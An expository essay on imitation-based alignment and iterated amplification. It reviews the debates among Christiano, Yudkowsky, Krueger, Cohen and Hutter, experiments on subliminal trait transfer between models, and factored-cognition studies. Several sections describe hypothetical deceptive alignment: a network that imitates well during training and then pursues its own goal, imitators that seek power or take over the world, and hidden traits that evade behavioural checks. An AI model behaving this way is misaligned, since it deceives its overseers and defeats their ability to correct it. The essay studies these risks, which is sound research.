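Because Christiano did not rely on perfect imitation, he needed another solution to the X-and-only-X problem. In his view, misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, not from inexact copying itself. For example, training on approval can reward a system for deceiving the person who rates it. He therefore wanted imitators that pursue no harmful aim of their own, even if they "mess up all over the place". Their mistakes would make them less competent, which amplification would have to make up for, but being much less intelligent than the person would not make them misaligned.

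Christiano proposed two ways to get such imitators. *Informed oversight* means giving an overseer enough information to recognize when an action serves a harmful purpose. In the cube example, the overseer needs to know why the program uses memory as it does, and the system that wrote the program may contain that information. He suggested training a second model to explain the first one's actions, with shared weights so that the second can use whatever the first has computed. The overseer also has to be more capable than the system it checks, and amplification is again supposed to provide that capability.

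The second is *worst-case training*. Ordinary training reduces an imitator's average error, so a model that behaves terribly in one situation out of ten million can score almost perfectly. Its training data may never include that situation. Christiano described three ways to address this. Developers could search for situations where the model is likely to behave badly, prove that it won't, or understand its internal workings well enough to see why it won't.

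Christiano admitted that informed oversight and reliability were both unsolved problems, and wrote that he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if someone persuaded him that either was impossible. His reply to Yudkowsky therefore removes the need for exact copying only if both problems can be solved and amplification works well enough to provide the overseer.

Yudkowsky expected trained systems to keep what he called squiggles, inputs that look ordinary but make the system behave in ways its designers didn't intend, like the slightly altered images that fool image classifiers. He didn't think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Christiano gave alignment methods a more than one in three chance of scaling well with AI capabilities, and understood Yudkowsky to give them less than a 10% chance.

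They also disagreed about what an imitator has to keep. Christiano mainly wants it to be *corrigible*, meaning disposed to cooperate with the people in charge, for instance by being honest and open to correction. This may be easier to copy than everything a person values. A participant in a later discussion recalled that he and Christiano had tested the idea by asking whether people working as assistants to aliens could, if they tried their hardest, help them without causing a disaster. The participant first feared that the assistants would need to understand countless details of alien life, but he later became more hopeful, because there are not many ways to cause an existential catastrophe and people could usually see one coming.

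Yudkowsky thought corrigibility was less natural. He compared a very intelligent system that defers to people with one that is brilliant at everything but permanently believes 51 (3 × 17) is prime. Such a mind may be possible, but as it became more able and reflected on its own thinking, nearly everything it learned would push it to correct the false belief. He thought deference would come under similar pressure, so an imitator could copy a person's cooperative behaviour at one level of ability and lose it at the next.

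### Whether learning to imitate produces a planner

In his 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger raised the possibility that learning to imitate people creates a system with its own aims. He argued that people plan, and a flexible learner that favours simple explanations should discover a good approximation of whatever process produces their decisions, so it will learn to plan too. But it probably won't learn exactly the same process. For example, H might only consider consequences over the next few years and settle for a result that is good enough, while the imitator infers a version of her planning without either limit. Such a planner could seek power or resources as a means to its ends, even though H never would.

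Krueger was unsure how serious this is. He noted that small mistakes in imitating a person may be harmless, and that designers could choose a type of model that can't learn to plan.

Cohen first took Krueger to mean that the imitator would plan like a person but pursue slightly wrong goals, and he didn't think this would lead to catastrophe. Krueger said he was worried about superhuman planning, because planning without human limits is simpler to describe. Cohen then argued that a Bayesian predictor would immediately reject superhuman planning as an explanation of the person's behavior, because a superhuman planner would take over the world in pursuit of almost any goal, and the person in the training data never does.

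Krueger called this a very good argument, but said he was imagining a neural network, which learns differently. It might suddenly learn to plan, and only later learn that people plan with shortcuts and restrictions. Until then, it would plan without human limits.

Cohen's argument has another weakness. The evidence rules out a superhuman planner only if the training data includes situations in which that planner and the person would act differently. When H chooses between two subquestions about a tunnel, neither choice gives her a chance to take over the world. A planner with unlimited ambitions might choose the same subquestion as H, so thousands of such examples would be little evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity to take over.

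Another participant pointed out that a discriminator might catch obvious cases, such as an imitator that tried to seize the laboratory by force. But the discriminator would have to generalize to situations outside its training, and to catch a subtle plan it would have to examine the imitator's internal states. Krueger replied that he didn't expect developers to have such an ideal discriminator when they first build systems that imitate people, and that he was asking what might go wrong in practice.

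### Cohen and Hutter's defence

Cohen and Hutter extended Cohen's side of this debate into a general defence of imitation. They observe that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor copy of anyone. Because training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, they think any argument that imitation leads to catastrophe must justify every step very carefully. They answer six such arguments, two from Yudkowsky and one each from Krueger, Christiano, Gwern Branwen, and Hubinger and colleagues.

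They give two answers to Krueger. The first is that a predictor has to explain all its data, and an explanation in which people act like people in most situations but plan perfectly in a few would be strangely complicated. The second is that no one has ever planned without limits in the sense Krueger needs, so even the most thorough human effort looks different from an attempt to take over the world just to be sure of succeeding. They expect an advanced algorithm to correct an initial explanation that is slightly wrong. This works for a learner with enough data and capacity to find the correction, but it doesn't address what a half-trained network might do, or one too small to represent all of a person's limits.

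Yudkowsky's two arguments concern the reasoning inside a good imitator. Predicting a person well may require deciding what to think about, so some part of the imitator might pursue accurate predictions as a goal and seize control of the world to make them more accurate. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has never seen its choices affect anything outside the imitator's own computation. The simplest model of its influence covers only that computation, and it has no reason to adopt a more complicated one.

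The other argument is that an imitator able to simulate human planning must be able to plan, and could use that ability for its own goals. Cohen and Hutter point out that a planning routine needs a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of their effects, and that it only returns a plan, which something else has to carry out. A routine may find which emails would get a computer factory built, for example, but the factory won't be built unless someone sends them.

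Both replies are strongest for a system that only predicts, whereas people or software act on an assistant's output. A language model was also trained on many descriptions of how language models work and what people do with them, so it wouldn't have to originate the idea that its computation affects the outside world. Cohen and Hutter would still say that connecting the model's own choices to those effects adds complexity that prediction doesn't require. Their argument doesn't settle how much this matters in a trained network, which is an empirical question.

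In *deceptive alignment*, an idea Cohen and Hutter take from Hubinger and colleagues, part of the network has its own goal. It understands that training will change it if it imitates badly, so it imitates well until training is over and then pursues its goal. Cohen and Hutter doubt that it would form these beliefs, since predicting people doesn't require it to think of itself as something that persists from one update to the next. They also argue that training would gradually remove it. Another part of the network has to work out what the person would do, and the deceptive part only approves the answer during training. A component that always approved would do equally well, so further training should put the deceptive part's parameters to better use.

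Cohen and Hutter say this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the design of the network. If the network uses the same parameters in several places, the scheming part and the imitating part may overlap. They expect the scheming to fade even then, just as a network that recognizes both images and music loses its ability to recognize music when it trains only on images, but they offer no experiment to support this prediction.

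Christiano argued that a predictor that considers many explanations for its data might consider one in which intelligent beings in another universe are producing it. These beings would imitate people accurately for a long time, then insert a well-timed mistake to gain influence over our world. He thought only that this might be true of the AI systems people will actually build. Cohen and Hutter answer that any predictor that takes this explanation seriously should prefer a simpler version that leaves out the beings. They disagree with Christiano about which explanation is simpler for an ideal predictor, so it is hard to say what either view implies for a real one.

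In Branwen's scenario, a model comes to treat its own recent outputs as the origin story of a superintelligence and continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author can write such a story but doesn't know how to take over the world. The author would therefore describe a successful plan only in general terms, and so would an imitation of the author.

### From imitators of people to imitators of groups

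That reply to Branwen depends on human ignorance, but amplification is meant to produce a demonstrator that knows more than a person. If such a demonstrator wrote a story about a takeover, the plan in it might work. The reply to Krueger also becomes weaker, because it relies on a visible difference between human effort and perfect planning, and that difference should shrink as the demonstrator improves.

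Cohen and Hutter's opening argument has the same limit. The fact that no person has ever taken control of humanity is good evidence about people but no evidence about a vast group of models working under an imitation of a person. Arguing that each amplified system is safe because the models in it are copies of a safe system assumes the second of Yudkowsky's conditions, that DD-imitations preserve the goodness of the original people, and Cohen and Hutter don't argue for that. Their replies about the imitator's internal workings carry over best, since those don't depend on whom it imitates.

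A similar problem came up in a debate about building on their paper. One participant objected that a pure imitator can't keep learning as a person does, which would make it much less capable. Its designers could add a way to learn, but then it would no longer be a pure imitator, and the argument that imitation is safe would not cover what it learned. Amplification also adds ability, and it needs its own safety argument too.

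### Whether hidden traits pass from model to model

These arguments mostly concern systems that don't exist yet, but experiments can test one part of the question, whether a model that learns to imitate another model's harmless outputs also acquires its character. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that it can, and called the effect *subliminal learning*.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment. An instruction tells a teacher model that it loves a certain animal. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers, and a filter removes any answer that contains something other than correctly formatted numbers. A student that starts as a copy of the same model, without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers. A control student trains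 on numbers from a model that received no such instruction. Both students then answer questions such as which animal they like best.

The students often picked up the teacher's preference, more strongly for politicians than for animals. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, the student based on the model Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control. The preference was almost undetectable in the numbers themselves. A simple classifier scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, at distinguishing a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones. A discriminator or a human overseer who read the training data would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

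The results varied widely, though. For elephants, dogs and tigers, Qwen students became *less* likely to name the teacher's favourite. The effect was generally weaker when the teachers wrote chess moves instead of numbers, and a third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect with any trait or task. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect on seven further tasks. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that hidden traits can survive a faithful paraphrase of the training text, so H may not remove them by putting a model's answer into her own words.

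In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how the trait passes from teacher to student. They found that an instruction to love an animal works much like adding a fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to the model's internal activations. The student learns a similar vector because it helps reproduce the numbers the teacher wrote, and the vector also changes what the student says about animals. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the training data, nearly all of the effect disappeared. The same vector represents something different in another model, which would explain why traits seldom pass between unrelated models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can sometimes do so if the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

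Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small correction to them. The correction's *rank* limits how complex it can be. The table shows how often a student model mentioned wolves after learning from a teacher model that favoured them. The student was trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction, then answered questions with the same instruction, with none, or with one that called it ChatGPT. Before training, the model mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time.

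| Instruction during the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

Changing the opening instruction removed most of the effect, and the effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also found that traits transferred only in low-rank training (LoRA), but they explain how this happens and don't dismiss it as an artifact. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results by fine-tuning OpenAI's models through its public service. OpenAI doesn't say how that service trains them, so nobody outside the company can check whether those results also depended on LoRA.

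### Ten generations of copying

Iterated amplification repeats distillation many times, so it matters whether a trait fades or builds up. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment for ten generations. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had each write number sequences. A fresh copy of the original model trained on those numbers, then wrote the numbers for the next generation. Only the first teachers trained on text about owls.

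The teachers mentioned owls in all their answers to questions about choosing an animal. The first students did so in 55.6% of their answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. Most of the loss came in the first step, and each later step reduced the rate by less. Vo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the trait would eventually vanish or settle at a low level.

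Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's activations had moved from the original model's in the direction that the owl-loving teachers' activations had moved. After ten generations, this measure was still at about 57% of the teachers' level. The tenth-generation students still carried the trait even when their answers didn't show it. Without the standard opening instruction, they never mentioned owls, yet the measure was positive for every question. The researchers then added the shift in each tenth-generation student's activations to the original model. At the highest strength, this made the original model mention owls in 7% to 35% of its answers, depending on the student, even without the opening instruction.

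This supports Christiano's view that an overseer needs access to a model's internals, since these students could have passed a behavioural test. But Vo and colleagues knew they were looking for owls, and built their main measure from the teachers. An overseer checking for an unknown fault would have neither advantage. She could add the student's shift to the original model without needing a teacher, but she would still need to ask questions that bring out the fault.

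The experiment followed only one harmless trait in one model, always trained with low-rank LoRA. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because unusually many of those teachers' answers passed the filter. Across eight teachers trained the same way, the share of answers that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a fourth chain, where most of the teacher's data failed the filter, the trait didn't reach the students. Vo and colleagues also describe a related study by Roe and others, which followed seven traits through repeated fine-tuning. Those traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

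Subliminal learning is mainly a danger for DD-imitations. It appears most reliably when teacher and student start from the same model, so a student trained only on H's own answers has no model from which to inherit a trait this way. The risk begins when an earlier version of X contributes to H's answers, and it grows when H′ takes her place, particularly if H′ and every version of X come from the same base model. No one has yet tested whether the effect occurs when a person reads the teacher's replies and writes her own answers for the student to train on.

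The slow decay is reassuring if the trait is a fault, but good conduct might also fade. This could happen over ten rounds, as it did with the preference for owls, if X behaves well only because its first version learned to from H, and later versions train on work that seldom calls for honesty or restraint. Christiano's scheme is meant to prevent this by having H, or an imitation of her, take part in every round and by training X directly on the resulting answers. How well this works depends on how many of those answers show the conduct that X has to keep.

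## Whether many weak imitators can do hard work together

Christiano accepts imitators that make many ordinary mistakes, as long as they pursue no harmful aim, and relies on amplification to make up for the lost competence. A group of weak copies therefore has to do work that none of them could do alone. A set of agents is *universal* if enough of them, suitably organised, can reach any level of competence. If people are universal but rough copies of them are not, repeated amplification will stall at some level, however much computing power the designers add.

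### Climbing in steps

*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) illustrates a single step of amplification with the question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A question-answering system, A, can't answer this alone. A person with access to A asks it how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water. A gives figures of 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so the person answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. The person and A together form the amplified system, A⁺.

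Christiano writes A ⪰ B if we would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to arise. A system C is *reachable* from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if C is reachable from some intermediate system B that is reachable from A. B may be worse than A⁺, so the definition allows for imperfect imitation. A distilled copy can be worse than the group it copies, provided the next group is better than the last. Ideally, every system would be reachable from one that does nothing.

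If repeated amplification fails to turn weak systems into strong ones, there is an *obstruction*, a division of all systems into a low set and a high set such that amplifying a low system never produces one as good as a high system. Christiano's example is a person whose brain contains an arbitrary rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. She listens to a string at one bit per second and then announces its value, which nobody can find out in any other way. If amplification lasts one day, no number of copies of her can learn the value of a string longer than 86,400 bits, because no copy has time to hear the whole string.

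A less artificial example is a group of people who have never learned calculus and must write a very good textbook on general relativity, with each person working for only one day. The natural approach requires at least one of them to understand relativity, and perhaps no one could learn it in a day, whatever they were shown. The understanding would then have to be spread across many people, who would somehow still write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano said this sounds hard. He also thought that concepts slightly too complicated for any one copy were the most interesting obstacle to study.

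### Inventing what no member understands

In a similar challenge, Yudkowsky asked how a group of agents could invent *Hessian-free optimization*, a method for training neural networks, if each could run for at most one day. The agents start out knowing only concrete arithmetic and are clever enough to understand algebra by the end of the day.

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce its error. The gradient lists how the error changes with each weight, and the Hessian lists how each of those slopes changes as any weight changes. For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries, too many to write down. Hessian-free optimization never writes it down. It only needs to know how the gradient changes along a chosen direction v, which it can estimate as

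(g(w + εv) − g(w)) / ε,

where w is the list of weights, g is the gradient and ε is a small number. From a series of such estimates, the method finds a good way to change the weights.

An agent that knows algebra could do this subtraction and division if given the two gradients. But inventing the method requires recognizing that curvature would help, that the full table is impractical to compute, and that this fraction avoids the need for it. Yudkowsky chose the example because it lacks a simple metaphor. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of no similar picture of Hessian-free optimization that an engineer could use in a design. Even if one exists, he thought it very unlikely that someone who didn't understand calculus would come up with it.

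Yudkowsky ruled out one easy way to meet the challenge, which is to have people carry out a computer program by hand. People who can follow simple rules can run any program this way, including one much cleverer than they are. He compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following written instructions. The group has the program's competence, but its members can't direct the program because they don't understand what it is doing, so the group may not behave well even if its members do. Yudkowsky called Christiano's scheme a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and recalled that Christiano found the name amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

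Yudkowsky accepted that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. But the version of the proposal he had heard allowed each simulated person only a day, because collecting enough examples of people working for a month would cost too much. As he understood it, the first agents would also be less intelligent than an average person. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

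Christiano replied that the obvious way to convince him was to run the experiment. He didn't mean Hessian-free optimization itself, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time, but he expected groups to do things that looked even harder to him. He thought the dispute was about "the decomposability of cognitive work", and hoped to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results.

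Such a test is hard to make decisive. A group a million times larger might succeed where a small group failed. Success at a task that someone already knows how to split is also only weak evidence that the group could invent a new method.

### What splitting a task loses

Some human abilities can't be broken into smaller tasks. Wei Dai's example is translation. A person who has read many French sentences alongside their English versions can translate a new one, but she may be able to use what she has learned only by translating. She can't hand the work out in pieces. A worker who sees only the French word "avocat", for instance, has to guess whether it means "lawyer" or "avocado".

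Christiano proposed splitting such tasks anyway, even though translations would get worse because no translator would see the whole sentence. After enough rounds of amplification, the system might have no knowledge of French and have to fall back on advice such as consulting a dictionary. He described this as replacing the original overseer with an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He wanted this restriction for security, since a simple, common question is less likely to contain something that misleads her.

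A group of impoverished overseers might still be universal. Christiano pointed out that any such group will fail at problems that need knowledge it doesn't have, including some that one person could solve. He thought this might be acceptable if the group can store what it learns and is good at using outside information, such as dictionaries and human experts. Universality here concerns how well the group reasons and learns, whatever it knows at the start. For example, a group that no longer knew French could relearn it, though he acknowledged that relying on outside sources has risks.

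If the impoverished overseer is universal, her answers form a small "core" for reasoning. In principle, a designer could write them all in an enormous table and produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour by consulting it enough times. If people are universal, some core must exist, because the designer could include every question a person could express in a lifetime. Finding a small one probably requires a better understanding of intelligence. Christiano thought that, if amplification works well, the core is about equally likely to be explicit and understood by researchers or messy and learned from people. The quality of the imitation matters most for a messy core, because nobody could write the missing parts by hand.

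A group could avoid some of these losses by giving the whole sentence to its best translator, if it knew who that was. The group would then do as well as she could alone, but no better, and she would be exposed to the long, unusual inputs that Christiano wanted to keep away from her.

Knowledge of a person's values may be lost in the same way. H might need much longer than a day to decide how many months of torn-up streets she would accept for a lower maintenance bill, and then no group of one-day copies could report her considered view. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano explains that he did not consider this obstruction important because a very able system with only a basic grasp of human preferences could stay under people's control and learn the rest later. Until then, it would have to be especially cautious, since it might otherwise do terrible things without recognizing them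 as terrible.

### Whether there is a competence floor

Weak imitators could also fail because they gain too little from working together. Suppose competence is a single number and cooperation raises it by 10%. The next model will be better than the last only if distillation loses less than 9.1% of the group's competence. Now suppose distillation always loses 8%. Able imitators gain 15% from cooperation, while poor ones gain only 5% because they ask unhelpful subquestions. If these rates hold for ten rounds, the able imitators become 76% more competent and the poor ones 29% less. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how there could be a minimum level of competence below which each round makes the model worse. Below that level, extra copies help only if they raise the gain from cooperation above 8.7%.

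Christiano and colleagues expected cooperation to help, because organisations often do much better than individuals. They also thought copies of X would be easier to coordinate than people. The copies can work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel, and they have no careers or conflicting interests to manage.

One critic of the whole approach doubted that shared interests remove most of the difficulty. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who were broadly on the same side, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He thought much of the trouble in organisations comes from lack of information, because even when everyone is honest, it is hard to tell which part of a joint effort caused a success or failure. Wei Dai, who was also sceptical of HCH, answered that economists' explanations of inefficient organisations mostly depend on people having different interests.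 He also asked why an unlimited supply of honest workers could not overcome the remaining problems. Evidence from human organisations can't settle this, because none has had both members with identical aims and free labour.

An imitator doesn't need to know much about transit to be useful in a group, but some abilities are hard to do without. It has to split a question into easier parts that together answer it, and notice when the replies conflict or leave something out. It also has to say when it doesn't know, because H usually sees only a short answer and can't tell a guess from a finding. Ordinary imitation can discourage this, because it rewards confident guessing when the amplified system always gives a definite verdict.

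### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and his colleagues tested the loop on five small algorithmic tasks. They replaced the person with a hand-written program that could already split each task, so H′ learned to imitate that program. The table describes the tasks and shows how many times training called the program.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k repeats of a fixed shuffle of 64 items? | Do half the repeats, then the other half, with one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
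| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions? | Look up its definition and evaluate the variables it mentions | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps does it take to get from x to y in a network of 64 points? | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there and add one | 24,000 |
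| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all six-bit inputs that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

To find where an item ends up after 13 repeats of a shuffle, for example, the program queries X for the item's position after 6 repeats. It then queries X for where an item starting from that position will be after another 6, and looks up the effect of one more. Looking up a single shuffle is a *primitive question*, which always gets a correct answer, and these lookups supply the system's information about the particular shuffle. The program can handle 2 or 3 repeats with lookups alone. X learns those cases first, which makes 4 to 7 repeats possible, then 8 to 15, and so on up to 63.

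X started on problems of size 8, and the size increased whenever X correctly predicted at least 85% of the answers it was learning from. Christiano and colleagues compared this with training a model directly on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks, taking at most modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only the thousands of calls in the table. This reduced the expert's work, but X still had to train on a great many questions that H′ and X answered together.

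When replies were inconsistent or inconclusive, the program returned a question mark instead of an answer. Christiano and colleagues left question marks out when they measured whether X was ready for larger problems, so that X couldn't advance just by predicting them, which is easy and doesn't show that it has mastered the task.

The program for shortest paths also checked its helpers' answers. To find the first step from x to y, it asked X for that step, then got a second candidate by either asking again or choosing a random neighbour of x. It tested whether each candidate was really next to x. If both were, it asked X for their distances to y and kept the closer one. X answered at random when training began, so the result was at first little better than a guess, but the comparison made the group slightly more accurate than X alone and so gave X better answers to learn from. A group can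 therefore improve on its members without finding easier subquestions, if it has a reliable way to compare their suggestions.

These results support the claim that the loop can be stable without an outside measure of success. They barely test universality, because the designers supplied the methods for splitting tasks, checking answers and admitting ignorance. Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate the untidy way people would do it.

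### People who each saw part of a task

The research organisation Ought (2018) studied *factored cognition*, the idea of dividing mental work into small pieces that different workers can do without knowing the whole. It tested this with people instead of models, in seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. Participants used software called Mosaic, in which each person works on one part of a tree of questions. Ought called the sessions exploratory and did not count them as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

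That autumn, Ben Goldhaber and colleagues ran a relay in which a programmer worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the problem. One of these programmers working alone would have taken about 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Working 48 hours in total, 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, but the time was spread unevenly and many chains of programmers were short. Goldhaber and colleagues did not run a controlled comparison with people working alone, and the volunteers had little practice in dividing up work.

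In the longest chain, 41 people spent a total of nearly seven hours on one problem, and a mistake in one line of their code was still there when the last player finished. Each player had ten minutes, including the time to read the problem, the notes and the program, which left little time to find a bug. Players made more progress when an earlier player had defined a self-contained job. One participant recalled a problem that needed a fast test for prime numbers, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding anything else. In such cases, the players' programming ability mattered less than whether someone had split the problem well.

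Ought later split up the judging of an expert's work instead of the work itself. Christiano had suggested in *Capability amplification* that the two are about equally hard, because a group that can evaluate arguments can create them much more easily. In Ought (2020), an expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and another expert chose quotations to rebut it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to be valid.

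At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates and accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed a threshold. The table gives the results for the claim alone, for the claim with quotations, and for the full argument with subclaims.

| What the judges evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
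| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%, so splitting the evaluation seems to have helped a little. But Ought chose the threshold and the way of combining estimates separately for each row, after seeing the results. With three other settings, accuracy on the full arguments was 67%, 59% and 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought couldn't tell whether the full arguments really worked better than quotations alone.

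In one setting, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they overlooked that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. But his excitement was about the film's artistic view of history. Each subclaim looked relevant, and none of them showed that evidence linking his excitement to the film's politics was missing.

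Other evidence was hard to split for the same reason that translation is. Quotations about "rich kids" and "slumming brats" seemed to support the claim that a film was about high-school activists. The rest of the review showed that the people in the film were older, but the clues were scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters of text, and the rebuttal had to use quotations of about 200 characters. Some true claims failed for a similar reason, since a reviewer can spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film seem innovative without saying so in any one sentence.

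Ought hoped that larger trees, and rebuttals in the critic's own words, would fix much of this. A poor result from trees with one to five steps is weak evidence against a scheme meant to use enormous ones. Still, the judges were real people, not imitations, and they had trouble noticing what was missing from a short argument. If imitators are worse at this, adding more steps could lead them to miss more gaps.

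### Summarising whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to a realistic task by training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to summarise entire novels. The model summarises short sections, then summarises those summaries, and continues until one summary covers the whole book. It was trained on example summaries written by people and on people's comparisons of its own attempts. Because the model had already condensed the smaller parts, people could supervise the later stages quickly without reading the book.

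The summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human summaries for only about 5% of the books. Another model that answered questions from the summaries alone got competitive results on NarrativeQA, a test of understanding books and film scripts. Wu and colleagues therefore showed that a model can do useful work on a text too long for its supervisors to read if the work is split into many smaller tasks that the supervisors can judge.

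Books are convenient to split because they already come in order, and the same instruction works at every level. But a small event in chapter 2 of a novel may only become important in chapter 30. Nothing in chapter 2 alone shows that the event matters, so a model summarising that chapter may leave it out, and no later step can recover it. The judges of the film reviews had the same difficulty, since the importance of one passage depended on others they couldn't see.

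### When one worker does better alone

A group that performs worse than a single expert can still be useful in iterated amplification, because it only has to outperform one copy of the current model. The model trained on the group's answers may also avoid some of the inefficiency of splitting up the task, since it doesn't have to work through the group's steps.

A stricter test would compare the group with one copy of the model that gets the same total computation. Current language models can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, with the whole problem in view. If one model does better this way than a tree of copies, the designer can distil its long answers and skip the tree. This would still turn slow work into fast work, but H would no longer choose the subquestions or weigh the replies, which is how her judgment is supposed to enter the system. The 2018 experiments compared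 amplification with training on correct answers, and Ought compared judges who saw parts of an argument with judges who saw only the claim. Neither compared a group with one worker who had the same total time and the whole task.

The old results suggest that splitting a task should work well when its parts can be studied separately, as with construction costs, maintenance and passenger numbers in a transit comparison, or when a document is too long for one worker. A single worker should do better when the meaning of one part depends on the rest, as in translating a sentence, debugging another person's program or understanding an ironic review. Models have improved greatly since GPT-3, but they may have improved as much at working alone as at dividing work, so better models don't by themselves strengthen the case for splitting.

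## How errors spread through the scheme and how far voting removes them

Splitting a task into parts creates more chances for error. Suppose H consults ten copies of X, each copy fails independently 1% of the time, and a single failure spoils her answer. All ten copies succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰, so the amplified system fails 9.6% of the time. If distillation reproduces that system exactly, the new model also fails 9.6% of the time. In the next round, H consults ten copies of the new model, and the amplified system fails 63% of the time. After a third round, the system almost always fails.

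Distillation is inexact, and each round adds failures of its own. If every distillation spoils another 1% of answers, a model that learns from flawless answers fails 1% of the time, its successor fails 10.5% of the time, and the next one fails 67% of the time.

These figures assume that H never notices a bad reply. This is too pessimistic for ordinary mistakes, because she can question an absurd construction cost and ask another copy. Even so, with ten copies she has to catch nine bad replies in ten to be as reliable as one copy working alone. The assumption is more realistic for the failure that worries Christiano most, a copy that stops cooperating and tries to mislead her. As an illustration, he supposes that he would want to destroy the world on one day in a million. The ten levels of people he once imagined working up to general relativity would work about 1.1 billion days in total,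 and on roughly 1,100 of those days someone would want to destroy the world.

### Mistakes along a sequence of steps

Errors also build up within a single answer, because X continues from its own earlier sentences. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the classic bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If an imitator departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert reaches, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. This is because one early mistake may lead to situations the demonstrations didn't cover, where the imitator may get every remaining step wrong.

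For example, suppose X has to copy a yes-or-no value through 100 steps and miscopies it 0.1% of the time. If it always saw the correct previous value, as it does in training, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average. When it works from its own output, a wrong value stays wrong until another copying error reverses it, so the average rises to 4.7. Ross and colleagues quote the formula behind this figure to show that quadratic growth can occur.

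In their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the imitator acts, the expert states what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the imitator trains on those answers together with all the earlier ones. The expected extra cost is then about uTε, where ε now refers to situations the imitator itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If she can recover in a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the task. If she cannot recover, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a kart and playing Super Mario Bros. Applying it here would require H to correct X's unfinished reports as well as write her own.

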